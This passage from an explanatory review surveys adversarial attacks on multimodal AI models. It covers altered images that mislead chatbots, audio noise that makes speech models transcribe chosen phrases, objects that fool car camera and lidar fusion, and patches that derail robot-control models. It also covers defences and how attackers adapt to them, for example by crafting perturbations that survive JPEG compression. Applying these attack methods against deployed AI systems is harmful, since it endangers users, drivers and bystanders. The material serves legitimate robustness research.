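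The appearance of those remaining changes suggests a simpler explanation for part of the transfer. When Nie and colleagues amplified the perturbations, those from M-Attack and FOA-Attack looked fragmented, while O-Attack's contained clear outlines of the target. The altered picture may thus contain a faint but real drawing of an elephant, which any sufficiently sensitive model will detect, whatever its training data or design. This would also explain why success depends so much on the budget, and why Gemini described one altered picture of a toy fire engine as a duck superimposed on a colourful structure. The models would still be wrong to describe the elephant and leave out the ostrich, but their mistake would be to give a faint drawing more weight than the scene that people see. Showing models the perturbations without the ostrich would test this directly.

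## Do these attacks work on sound, sensors and robots?

The attacks on GPT-5.4 and other chatbots gave each model an image file with exactly the pixel values the attacker had chosen. An attacker who targets a car or a voice assistant usually has to change something in the world, such as an object on the road or the sound in a room. A camera or microphone then records the result, and the attacker does not control the recording.

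### What changes outside a file?

A printer's limited colours, changing daylight, compression by the recording device and distance can all weaken an attack. To see the effect of distance, suppose an attacker prints a poster covered in a checkerboard of tiny squares, alternately 8 brightness steps lighter and darker than the original picture, and a camera records each square as one pixel. From twice as far away, each pixel covers two lighter and two darker squares, so the changes cancel out. Changes made in squares eight times as wide would mostly survive, but the attacker would have 64 times fewer values to choose.

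Attackers deal with this by optimising over many simulated conditions. If t is a random combination of distance, angle, lighting and so on, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

average over t of L(F(t(x + δ)), chosen answer)

At each step, the attacker draws a few random conditions, computes the gradient under each and updates the pattern using the average. As with M-Attack's random crops, this gives little advantage to a pattern that works at only one distance. Researchers call the method expectation over transformation. Its best-known early product is a 3D-printed turtle by Athalye and colleagues, which a network classified as a rifle, as *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) recounts.

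Researchers also need simulation because an attack typically takes thousands of optimisation steps, and they can't drive a car past a new object after each one (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*). But an attack that works in simulation may fail in the real world, so it matters how researchers tested it. In this section, "digital" means that researchers altered a file or a recording, "simulated" means that the model acted in a virtual world, and "physical" means that a real sensor recorded a real object or sound.

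### How can a sound mislead a model?

A digital recording is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, often 16,000 per second. An attacker who can read the model's parameters can adjust these numbers by gradient steps, as with pixel values in an image. Kapoor and colleagues describe how Carlini and Wagner did this in 2018, refining a waveform until a speech recogniser transcribed it as any phrase they chose.

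Human hearing makes it harder to set a fair budget for audio perturbations. A loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch and time, an effect called masking. The same small noise can be inaudible under a loud vowel and obvious in a pause, so a limit on its amplitude does not determine whether people notice it. Qin and colleagues used masking to hide their perturbations from listeners.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, do not add noise to the waveform at all. Their attack has three steps:

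1. An encoder turns the recording into features that represent the sounds of speech.
2. The attacker changes these features by up to 10% of their overall size, so that the correct transcript becomes less likely for Whisper-small, an open speech recogniser from OpenAI.
3. A vocoder, a network that generates sound from features, turns the result back into a recording.

They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a recogniser transcribes "turn the lights off now" as "turn the light of now", two of the five words are wrong, so the rate is 40%.

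In the digital test on English speech, the attack raised Whisper-small's word error rate from 4.75% to 75.43%. The same recordings also misled models that Liao and colleagues had not used to create them, with error rates of 52.96% for Whisper-large and about 40% for two recognisers of a different design. The vocoder itself added few errors, as the rate was only 6.6% when the researchers left out the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser.

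Ten volunteers listened to the altered recordings and judged 86% of them indistinguishable from the originals. When the volunteers transcribed the recordings, their word error rate was 5.47%. The error rate matters more here because it shows that the correct transcript had hardly changed. Many studies of altered images don't include this kind of check.

### Does the attack survive playback in a room?

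Liao and colleagues also ran a small physical test with 100 sentences from three speakers. They played the recordings through a loudspeaker, re-recorded them with smartphones and transcribed the result. The word error rate was 7.45% for ordinary recordings and 78.23% for altered ones, so playback did not noticeably weaken the attack. All the tests took place indoors, with the phone facing the loudspeaker and the volume fixed.

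A targeted attack is harder to carry out with sound played through the air. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model that takes in sound and text and answers in text. With full access to the model, they searched for a noise that would make it write the wake-up phrase "Hey Qwen" when nobody had said it. They also tried longer phrases, such as a request to delete calendar events. As digital files, the noises worked in every test, even when their amplitude was limited to 1% of the maximum.

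They then played a "Hey Qwen" noise on a laptop and recorded it with a phone. Whether this physical attack worked depended entirely on the conditions they had simulated during optimisation:

| Simulated conditions | Success after playback |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Random starting point | 0% |
| Random starting point, background noise | 0% |
| Random starting point, missing frequency bands | 70% |
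| All three | 100% |

The missing bands probably matter because small loudspeakers and microphones weaken some frequencies. A noise that doesn't depend on those frequencies can still work when they are weakened. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists a 2020 attack in which other researchers also simulated a room's echoes so that the attack would keep working after playback.

Each rate in the table comes from only ten generated answers, with one laptop and one phone, and Sadasivan and colleagues don't report testing what listeners noticed. The noise in the physical test could reach 10% of the maximum amplitude, which many people would probably hear, though not as words. An attack counted as successful if the model just wrote the phrase. No calendar was connected, and a real assistant might use a separate wake-word detector. The attack still succeeded every time when the model was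 instructed to ignore background noise.

Changing the sample rate of the recorded noise by 20% reduced the attack's success to 0%, although the original file still worked after the same change. Compressing the recording with EnCodec, a neural network for audio compression, also reduced success to 0%. An attacker who expected these changes could simulate them too, so the results mainly show that the attack may fail under conditions left out of the simulation.

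The altered speech survived playback without any such simulation, probably in part because Liao and colleagues counted any wrong transcript as a success, whereas Sadasivan and colleagues needed one exact phrase. The speech-like sounds in the altered speech may also have helped, since loudspeakers and phones reproduce such sounds well. Neither study tested these explanations.

Sadasivan and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack, using a single noise meant to spoil the transcription of any speech it accompanies. In a digital test on 2,000 short clips, it caused a word error rate of 55%, compared with 21% for random noise with the same amplitude limit. With a limit ten times smaller, the gap narrowed to 28% versus 21%. In the physical version, Qwen2-Audio transcribed "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" as "Peter, look at the front of this dino."

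An attacker can also mislead an audio model with ordinary speech. In an example from *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), a speaker at the start of a recording asks whether a car horn has just sounded. The recording contains no horn, but when asked about it, the model gives exact times for the sound. In digital tests with sounds chosen to be misleading, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted such false claims in 28.32% of cases when they were in the typed question and in 94.57% when they were part of the recording. The model treats a statement about the scene as evidence of what is in it, much as an image model can go by a written label instead of the object pictured.

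### Does a second sensor protect a vehicle?

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with a laser scanner, or lidar, which measures the distance to thousands of points by reflecting light pulses off them. A poster or sticker can mislead a camera, which records colour and texture, but leave the scanner's measurements of shape almost unchanged. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes such an attack, using posters that look like part of the road. Attacks on scanners usually require more complex equipment, such as laser diodes or an industrial 3D printer.

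Combining the sensors, called fusion, should help if they fail separately. Suppose a poster makes the camera miss an obstacle 90% of the time, while the scanner misses it 1% of the time. If one sensor's detection is enough and their errors are independent, the car misses the obstacle only 0.9% of the time. This calculation fails if one object misleads both sensors, or if the fusion step overrides the correct sensor.

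Cao and colleagues built an object that misleads both the scanner and the camera. They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the points on its surface, which changed both the scanner's measurements and the shading in the camera image. They simulated both sensors in a way that let them compute gradients, then used those gradients to adjust the shape until the driving software no longer detected the object. The attack assumed full knowledge of the software, which came from two open projects, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.

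| Test | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes | Digital | Over 91% success |
| 3D-printed object, scanner on a real vehicle | Physical | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Printed object, both sensors, miniature scale | Physical | Missed at 85–90% of 20 positions |
| Apollo car approaching an altered cone | Simulated | Collision in all 100 runs |
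| Apollo car approaching an ordinary cone | Simulated | No collisions |

This is strong evidence that fusion did not guarantee safety in 2021. But the physical evidence is incomplete, because the full-scale test used only the scanner and the test of both sensors used miniatures. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) offers some support for using simulation instead, at least for scanners. It tested whether simulated attacks carried over to the real world and concluded that simulation can be an effective substitute for physical tests.

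Newer detectors merge sensor data into a map of the surroundings seen from above. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three of them digitally by inserting a traffic cone into recorded drives. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence in the cone fell from at least 0.3 to below 0.3. BEVFusion and DeepInteraction both use cameras and a scanner, but their version of the 2021 attack succeeded in only 3.01% of cases against BEVFusion, compared with 72.54% against DeepInteraction. They adapted the method to produce one shape for all scenes, so these figures may understate what the original could do.

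BEVFusion's resistance failed when Cui and colleagues optimised the cone's colours as well as its shape. This new attack succeeded in 80.72% of cases against BEVFusion and 100% against DeepInteraction. The researchers then showed the altered cone to one sensor at a time, while the other received the ordinary cone. The table gives the detector's average confidence that there is a cone in the right place.

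| Sensor that received the altered cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Camera | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| Laser scanner | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

The scanner gave DeepInteraction almost no protection. It still measured an ordinary cone, but the altered camera image alone made the cone nearly disappear. BEVFusion mostly withstood the altered image and was more sensitive to the scanner data. A second sensor can therefore help, but how much depends on how the detector combines the data, so a buyer could not judge the protection from a list of the car's sensors.

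The altered cones can also lose much of their effect at distances and angles they weren't optimised for. BEVFormer, the third detector, uses only cameras and gave an unaltered cone a confidence of 0.793. A cone optimised at 6.5 metres and three angles lowered this to 0.068 at that distance. At 10 metres, the confidence fell only to 0.596. Turning the cone by 45 degrees, beyond the angles used in optimisation, also restored much of the confidence. Even 10 metres, the longest distance tested, is short for a road, since a car at 50 km/h covers it in about 0.7 seconds. To assess the danger, we would need to know whether the car detects the cone before it gets that close.

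The changes to the cone were also sizeable. For the two detectors with a scanner, individual colour values could change by 40% of the full range, and surface points could move by up to 10 centimetres. Cui and colleagues did not build the cone, so it is unknown how well a physical copy would work with real sensors.

Attackers can also try to make a car detect something that is not there. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) combines false signals to a camera and a scanner so that both appear to show an obstacle in the same place. The experiments fed the sensor outputs expected from such an attack into the software and did not use physical lasers. They therefore tested how sensor fusion handles matching false signals, but not whether an attacker could produce them on a road.

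In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars and found that only a few examined several sensors together. They also criticised how little real-world testing had been done. One of the few studies of combined sensors used objects that interfere with camera, scanner and radar at once, so adding a third kind of sensor does not rule out such an attack.

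### How does a wrong perception become a wrong movement?

A vision-language-action model controls a robot directly from pictures and instructions. It receives a camera image I and an instruction T, such as "pick up the orange juice and place it in the basket", and produces an action:

A = M(I, T) = (change in position, change in rotation, gripper open or closed)

The robot carries out this small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model computes the next action. A task may take hundreds of these steps. An attacker can alter the picture, the instruction or both.

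In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested all three options with a collection of attacks called VLA-Fool. They attacked OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its four groups of tasks test spatial relations, object recognition, different goals and long sequences of actions. An attack counted as successful if the robot failed its task. The table gives the lowest and highest failure rates among the four groups.

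| Change | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Vague words, such as "the one" for "the black bowl" | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| Looser spatial words, such as "near" for "between" | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Random code added to the instruction | 69.1% | 100% |
| Random Gaussian noise in the image | 19.1% | 86.7% |
| Scattered black and white pixels in the image | 76.2% | 96.7% |
| Optimised patch resembling an object in the scene | 64.0% | 94.6% |
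| Optimised patch on the robot's arm | 100% | 100% |
| Image and instruction altered together | 90.0% | 100% |

The attacker needed access to the model's parameters to make both the patches and the combined changes. The patch pattern was chosen to move the robot's actions as far as possible from the correct ones. The combined changes disrupted the match between parts of the image and words of the instruction, which made the robot fail almost every time, although the attacker had not aimed at any particular movement.

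Some of these failures would have happened without an attack, but Yan and colleagues do not report the robot's normal failure rate. The lowest rate under any attack gives a rough upper limit for it. With one kind of noise, the robot failed in only 14.3% of the spatial tasks, so it probably fails in no more than about that share without an attack. The 100% failure rate with the arm patch is clearly far higher. For the long tasks, the lowest rate was 33.3%, so more of those failures could have happened anyway.

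The smaller differences are less reliable. Many of the rates are exact multiples of 1/24, 1/30 or 1/42, which suggests that each comes from a few dozen runs. The paper's text also gives an average of 83.3% for a kind of noise that averages 53.8% in its table.

When instructions are altered, the action the test expects may again not be the correct one. "Pick up the one" is unclear to a person too, and some of the changes replace "red" with "blue" or add "not". A robot told not to open the middle drawer is right to leave it closed, even if the test counts this as a failure. The results for altered images are therefore better evidence that models can be misled.

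A robot's small error can grow because each movement affects what its camera sees next. Suppose a robot takes 50 steps towards a bowl, and a misleading patch shifts every step 2 millimetres to the left. If nothing corrects the error, the gripper ends up 10 centimetres from the bowl. Errors of the same size, randomly left or right, would typically add up to only 1.4 centimetres. The robot can normally use new pictures to correct itself, but a patch that stays in view can mislead it again at every step. The arm may also drift into positions that were rare in the model's training, where the model is less reliable even without the patch.

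Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, use this effect deliberately. Their attacker sees only the beginning of a task and designs one patch that stays for the rest. The patch makes the target object harder to recognize and the robot's path more curved, so that errors in perception and movement build on each other. They report much lower success rates in simulation and in physical tests. In VLA-Fool, too, the patch that resembles an object did the most harm in long tasks, which failed 94.6% of the time, compared with 64.0% to 77.8% in the other task groups. This is consistent with compounding errors, but long tasks are also harder without an attack.

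Earlier observations can also protect a system. BEVFormer, the camera-based car detector, uses stored information from recent images. When Cui and colleagues put the altered cone only in the current image and an ordinary one in the earlier images, the detector's average confidence was 0.239, compared with 0.103 when the altered cone appeared in every image. Memory therefore helps more against a brief disturbance than against an object that stays in view.

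Other attacks aim to control what a robot does, not just make it fail. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker places one patch in the robot's view to steer it towards a chosen action. The attacker may have full access to the model, or may only be able to submit pictures and instructions and observe the resulting actions. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) uses a single physical patch against several kinds of robot model, and the attacker positions the patch to choose which object the robot mishandles.

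All of these results come from researchers' experiments, not documented misuse. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but this is a count of crashes, not attacks. Crash reports might also miss such an attack, because a car that hit an altered cone would look much like one that failed to detect an ordinary cone.

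## What defences help, and how much?

Defenders can train a model to withstand altered inputs, clean the inputs before the model processes them, or check its answers before anyone acts on them. A test of a defence means little unless the attackers know about the defence and try to get round it. Such tests, called adaptive evaluations, have overturned many promising results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven worked mainly by depriving the attacker of useful gradients. Attacks that estimated the gradients in other ways broke six of the seven completely and one partly. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) cites this and similar studies as evidence that adaptive attacks can break most defences that come without a proof, with adversarial training as an exception.

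### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developers attack their own model throughout its training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as two nested searches:

choose θ to minimise the average, over training pairs (x, y), of
max L(F(x + δ; θ), y), over all changes δ within the budget

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct answer. In the inner search, the attacker looks for the most harmful permitted change to each picture, and in the outer search, the developer adjusts the parameters to reduce that harm. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current model and then trains the model on the altered pictures.

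Adversarial training moves the error zone away from the training pictures, ideally farther away than the budget, but doesn't remove it. It can also add errors on ordinary pictures. In the earlier example with cats and dogs, it would make the model rely on ear shape instead of the faint pixel pattern, which lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on ordinary pictures and raises it by 85 points under attack.

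Real networks show a similar trade-off. Mądry and colleagues tested an ordinary network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 3.5% after an attack with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training lowered the first figure to 87.3% and raised the second to 45.8%. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% under attack on the same collection. They predict that larger models and more data will raise this to about 90% at most. They estimate that people would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacked pictures no longer show what their labels claim. These are the invariance errors described earlier, and they limit the accuracy this kind of training should aim for.

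If the method's inner search takes ten steps, each training step needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one. Robustness also tends to require more training data, for the reasons Schmidt and colleagues gave.

Adversarial training has held up better than other defences because its tests normally give the attacker full access to the trained model. To get past it, the attacker must use changes the developers didn't train against. A model trained against pixel changes of up to 8/255 may fail at 16/255, and its training does not prepare it for a word printed across the picture.

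### Hardening the image encoder

Training a large multimodal model from scratch in this way would take a great deal of computing power, so researchers usually harden only its image encoder, starting from a trained CLIP model. The first well-known method was TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It attacks labelled pictures and trains the encoder to match each altered picture with the text of its correct class. With a budget of 1/255, TeCoA raised accuracy under attack by more than 31 percentage points on average across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

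TeCoA trains the encoder for one particular set of classes, which can damage what it has learned about everything else. FARE, from *Robust CLIP* by Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), needs no labels. If E₀ is the original encoder and E the new one, FARE trains E to minimise the average of

max ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖², over all changes δ within the budget

The new encoder E should therefore give an altered ostrich picture the same embedding that the original encoder E₀ gave the unaltered one. The permitted changes include leaving the picture unaltered, so E also stays close to E₀ on ordinary pictures. This lets developers put E into a system such as LLaVA without retraining the language model.

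The same property limits what FARE can repair, because the new encoder also learns the original's mistakes. If the original CLIP places a picture of a dog with the word "cake" pasted over it among pictures of cake, FARE trains the new encoder to place it there too. FARE removes sensitivity to small changes but not the errors that come from matching images with text.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training to build a CLIP model from scratch on web data, instead of starting from an ordinary encoder. They used it again while teaching a language model to answer questions about pictures. They report that their encoder was about 20% more robust on ImageNet than the best earlier ones, and that the complete system was about 30% more robust at captioning and 20% at answering questions. This suggests that light fine-tuning had missed much of the possible improvement,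 though the new approach required a far larger training run.

These results don't show how well a hardened encoder would withstand the attacks on commercial chatbots. FARE's encoders were trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, while O-Attack's main results use 16/255. Nie and colleagues attacked 24 ordinary, widely available models, so their tests don't compare hardened and unhardened versions of the same model.

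### Can cleaning remove the perturbation?

Cleaning tries to move the input back out of the model's error zone without changing the model. Sun and colleagues tested this in their caption-retrieval experiment with CLIP on Flickr30K, where BERT-Attack changed the text and PGD changed each image value by up to 2 brightness steps.

Three of the tested defences clean the picture. Bit reduction rounds the brightness values to fewer levels, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a neural purifier is a network trained to remove perturbations. For text, the defence was LanguageTool, a program that corrects spelling and grammar. Accuracy without any attack or cleaning was 77.9%.

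| Cleaning | Text attacked | Image attacked | Both, independently | Both, in coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 28.8% | 17.0% | 6.6% |
| Bit reduction | 48.9% | 66.3% | 47.0% | 45.5% |
| JPEG | 61.5% | 78.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Neural purifier | 59.7% | 75.5% | 54.5% | 45.2% |
| LanguageTool | 63.5% | 28.2% | 17.5% | 7.3% |
| Bit reduction and LanguageTool | 49.0% | 66.0% | 48.5% | 45.8% |
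| JPEG and LanguageTool | 62.9% | 78.6% | 60.3% | 51.8% |
| Neural purifier and LanguageTool | 60.5% | 75.5% | 55.5% | 45.5% |

JPEG compression completely undid the attack on the image. Correcting the text hardly helped, probably because BERT-Attack uses a language model to find natural replacements, which contain no spelling mistakes to correct. Most of the improvement against combined attacks therefore came from cleaning the image. Even the best combination of defences left accuracy 26 points below normal when the attacker had coordinated the changes to the image and text.

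The table also gives a rough idea of how much cleaning a picture lowers accuracy when nobody has altered it. In the column for attacked text, where the pictures are unaltered, bit reduction lowered accuracy by a further 12.9 points and JPEG compression by only 0.3 points. Both methods are fast. Sun and colleagues report that they add less than 0.01 seconds per picture, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for a neural purifier on a 224 by 224 pixel picture and 0.05 to 0.1 seconds for LanguageTool.

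They summarise each defence with a Defence Coverage Index, the share of attacks against which it meets a chosen standard. Here, a defence had to raise accuracy above its level under attack and above 50%. JPEG alone scored 0.50, and JPEG with LanguageTool scored a perfect 1.00. The score doubled even though adding LanguageTool raised accuracy by only 1.4 points for attacked text and 1.8 points for coordinated changes, just enough to meet the standard. A perfect score also seems too high for a defence that leaves nearly half of the answers wrong in the hardest case.

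In a separate test, JPEG compression reduced AnyDoor's success rate to zero. Without compression, AnyDoor succeeded in 96% of cases when it could change every pixel value by up to 32 steps, 20% when it was confined to the border and 15% when it was confined to the corners.

### What if the attacker expects JPEG?

Sun and colleagues correctly define the goal of an attacker who knows about the cleaning as finding an altered input x′ for which m(d(x′)) is wrong, where d is the cleaning step and m is the model. However, they report no experiments with an attack redesigned to survive the cleaning. The restored accuracy of 78.3% therefore applies to an attacker who prepared the picture for CLIP alone and didn't expect it to be compressed.

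JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Suppose it rounds to multiples of 16, and one pattern has a strength of 35, which becomes 32. An ordinary perturbation that raises the strength to 38 disappears, because 38 also becomes 32. An attacker who expects the rounding can instead raise the strength to 41, which becomes 48, so compression increases the change from 6 to 16.

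An attacker can do this even with a small budget. Raising all 64 values in a block by 2 steps raises the strength of its most basic pattern, overall brightness, by 16. The attacker can't do the same to every pattern at once, so compression still limits the choice of changes. But a perturbation designed to work after compression can be much more effective than one designed without compression in mind.

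Rounding makes the attack harder because a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded picture, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction. Athalye and colleagues solved this by compressing the picture normally to compute the loss, then calculating the gradient as though compression had left the picture unchanged. This gradient is approximate, but over many steps it is usually good enough. They broke several defences this way, including one that relied on transformations such as JPEG compression and bit reduction.

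Larger perturbations are also harder to clean. Sun and colleagues tested a different kind of failure, using images that make MiniGPT-4 break its rules. JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 22.5% when perturbations were limited to 16/255, but only from 85% to 32.5% when they had no limit. These attackers had not prepared for compression either. O-Attack's perturbations may also be harder to clean because they contain clear outlines of the target object, and JPEG preserves large shapes well.

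Cleaning is still worth using because it takes little computation and stops careless attacks. But it is weak evidence of safety against anyone who can find out or guess that a service compresses its pictures.

### How can a defence come with a guarantee?

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for a particular input. Within that limit, it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, including those designed to get around the defence.

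The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and takes the most common answer. This outvotes errors confined to small pockets, such as those Cao found around altered handwritten digits. If σ is the noise's standard deviation, p the probability of the most common answer and q the probability of the runner-up, the answer cannot change within a distance of

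radius = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

If σ = 0.1, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the radius is 0.05 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.23. This is the same distance as in the earlier example with noisy pictures, where an error on 1% of noisy copies implied an error 0.23 away if the boundary was flat. Smoothing uses that calculation to show how far the picture can move before the vote could change. Moving the picture also moves its noisy copies, and a flat boundary is the worst case for the defender. In that case, a move of 0.13 raises the share of wrong copies from 1% to about 16%. The wrong answer wins the vote only when its share reaches 50%, which takes a move of 0.23.

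This distance measures the size of the whole change, so it covers little when an attacker changes every value slightly. In a picture with 150,528 values, a distance of 0.23 allows only 0.15 of a brightness step per value, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Covering a change of 8 steps in every value would take a distance of 12.2. With the same probabilities, that requires noise with a standard deviation of about five times the full brightness range, which would leave nothing of the picture. A distance of 0.23 is more useful when the attacker changes only one value, because it then covers a change of up to 59 steps.

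Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5. Certifying each picture takes many runs of the model, because the defender has to estimate p and q from samples. Smoothing also suits classifiers better than chatbots. A chatbot may give a hundred differently worded captions for a hundred noisy copies of an ostrich picture, and the defender has to decide which captions count as the same answer before counting votes.

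### Guarantees for several inputs at once

Noise of this kind suits pictures, but a multimodal model may receive video and sound together, and an attacker can alter both. MMCert, the method of Wang and colleagues, counts how many parts of each input the attacker changes and sets no limit on how much each part changes. It works in three steps:

1. Draw a small random sample of parts from each input, such as frames from a video and values from a recording.
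2. Run the model on the sample alone and record its answer.
3. Repeat this many times and take the most common answer.

The guarantee relies on most samples missing the altered parts. In the test on recognising emotions, each clip had 108 video frames and 79,380 audio values, and the model received a random sample of 5 frames and 1,000 audio values at a time. If an attacker changes 8 frames and 8 audio values, a sample misses all the altered frames about 68% of the time and all the altered audio values about 90% of the time. It therefore misses both about 61% of the time, and the model's answers on those samples stay the same.

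The attacker controls at most the other 39%. In the worst case, the attacker moves 39 percentage points from the leading answer to the runner-up. The answer is therefore safe if its lead was more than about 78 points.

MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40% of the test clips at this level of attack, while randomised ablation, the older method it was compared with, certified none. Randomised ablation draws from a single pool of all the parts, so it can't take a larger share of one input than of the other. Choosing the shares separately helps when the attacker can alter one input more freely, because the defender can rely less on that input.

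When the attacker could change 10 frames and 10 audio values, MMCert certified nothing. The drop was sudden because Wang and colleagues ran the model only 100 times per clip. The required lead rises to about 93 points, but at their confidence level 100 runs can establish a lead of only about 83 points, even if they all agree. With 1,000 runs, some clips could probably have passed, but this would have taken ten times as much computation. A similar calculation applies to randomised ablation with 8 frames and 8 audio values, so the contrast between 40% and zero overstates the difference between the two methods.

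Certificates were easier to obtain against an attacker who could only add or delete parts. With 10 of each, MMCert still certified more than 40% of clips against additions and more than 60% against deletions.

However, the guarantee holds only if the attacker changes a small part of the input. It doesn't cover faint noise across a whole recording, which changes all 79,380 audio values, or O-Attack, which changes most of the pixels in a picture. Even small stickers can exceed the limit. MMCert's test on finding the road in a picture drew 9,000 of 465,750 colour pixels, and such a draw would miss a 10-by-10-pixel sticker only 14% of the time, which is far too rarely to guarantee the answer.

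The model also receives only about 5% of the video and 1% of the sound, which requires special training and discards information that harder tasks may need. And a certificate proves only that the answer won't change, so a wrong answer to the unaltered input can be certified too. Wang and colleagues count only certified answers that are also correct in their reported accuracy, but someone using the system doesn't know the correct answer in advance.

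### Does more reasoning help?

Sun and colleagues say misleading attacks work partly because models lack a "reasoning mechanism". If that were the main cause, current models that reason at length before answering should be harder to mislead.

Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. More effort didn't consistently lower the attack's success rate. On GPT-5.5, the rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% at high effort, and the average similarity to the target's description rose from 0.601 to 0.649. In one example, the model described the picture correctly when it answered directly but described the target scene after reasoning at high effort.

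The increase of 6 points is weak evidence that reasoning does harm. As in the tests with smaller budgets, the results are whole percentages, which suggests that the test used only about 100 pictures, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. The test is better evidence that reasoning gives no large protection. If high effort had halved the attack's success rate, a sample of that size would probably have shown it.

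An earlier study by OpenAI suggests the opposite. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) gave the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for each answer. In many tests, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as computation increased, though there were important exceptions. Most of the attacks used text, such as instructions hidden in a web page to distract the model from its task. More computation also helped against pictures that Dong and colleagues had altered in 2023 to mislead Bard.

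The two results are compatible if reasoning helps only when the model still has the information it needs. A model that reads a web page with a hidden instruction also has the user's original request, so it can compare the two and notice the conflict. When a crafted image misleads the image encoder, the encoder's output may no longer contain the evidence of a conflict.

In the notation of Jain and colleagues, the encoder turns the picture X into an embedding Z = E(X), and the answer is g(Z). Reasoning makes g a longer and more elaborate computation but doesn't change Z. If an altered ostrich picture had the same embedding as a real elephant picture, any g would give both pictures the same answer, however long it ran. An elephant in a river is a plausible scene, so a model that checks the scene for contradictions may find none.

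In practice the embeddings are not identical, and some traces of the original picture often survive. One model described a picture as distorted, and another described sheep in a truck with a boat on top. Reasoning about these traces could lead a model to doubt the picture. It could also lead the model to explain them away and describe the false scene more coherently, which might account for cases in which high effort made the attack succeed. Nobody has tested either possibility on these pictures.

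A model that can crop or enlarge the picture while it reasons gets a new embedding each time, so the argument about a fixed Z no longer applies. This might help against many attacks, but O-Attack is harder to counter because it optimises the picture over random crops, so the embedding of a new crop may also resemble the elephant's.

### Checks outside the model

A system can also limit the harm from a wrong answer without making wrong answers less likely. Sun and colleagues argue that such limits work better than changes to the model, and support this with their capacity formula, C = B log₂(1 + S/N). Here C is the harm an attacker can cause, B is the actions the system permits and S/N is the strength of the attack. If S/N is 1,000, halving it lowers C by only 10%, while halving B lowers C by 50% and reducing B to zero eliminates C.

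These percentages don't predict real harm, but the basic point is sound. A shopping assistant that can't issue refunds above 50 dollars won't issue a larger one, whatever it sees in a customer's photograph. Such a limit doesn't help when the wrong answer is itself the harm, as when an app gives a blind user a false description of a photograph. The output filter that Sun and colleagues recommend against rule-breaking doesn't help either, because it checks for forbidden content, and a false description of an elephant contains none.

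A check on a model's answer is useful only if the attack doesn't mislead the check as well. Asking a second chatbot about the same picture is a poor safeguard because the same perturbation can mislead both models into agreeing, as O-Attack's transfer to many models showed.

Different sensors offer more independence, provided data from one can't override data from the other. An altered camera image alone could mislead DeepInteraction. A safer design might run a separate detector on each sensor and brake if either reports an obstacle, but this would produce more false alarms. If each detector falsely reports an obstacle once in 1,000 frames, the combined system would have about two false alarms per 1,000 frames. Braking only when both detectors report an obstacle would nearly eliminate false alarms if they were independent, but an attacker could then hide an obstacle by misleading only one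 detector.

Provenance checks verify where a picture came from and whether anyone has altered it since. A camera can compute a short digital fingerprint of each picture and sign it with a secret key. Changing even one pixel value changes the fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches. An attacker therefore can't add noise of any size to a signed file without being detected, and the defender doesn't need to know how the attack works. Sun and colleagues list cryptographic signatures as a direction for future research, to block inputs from unverified sources.

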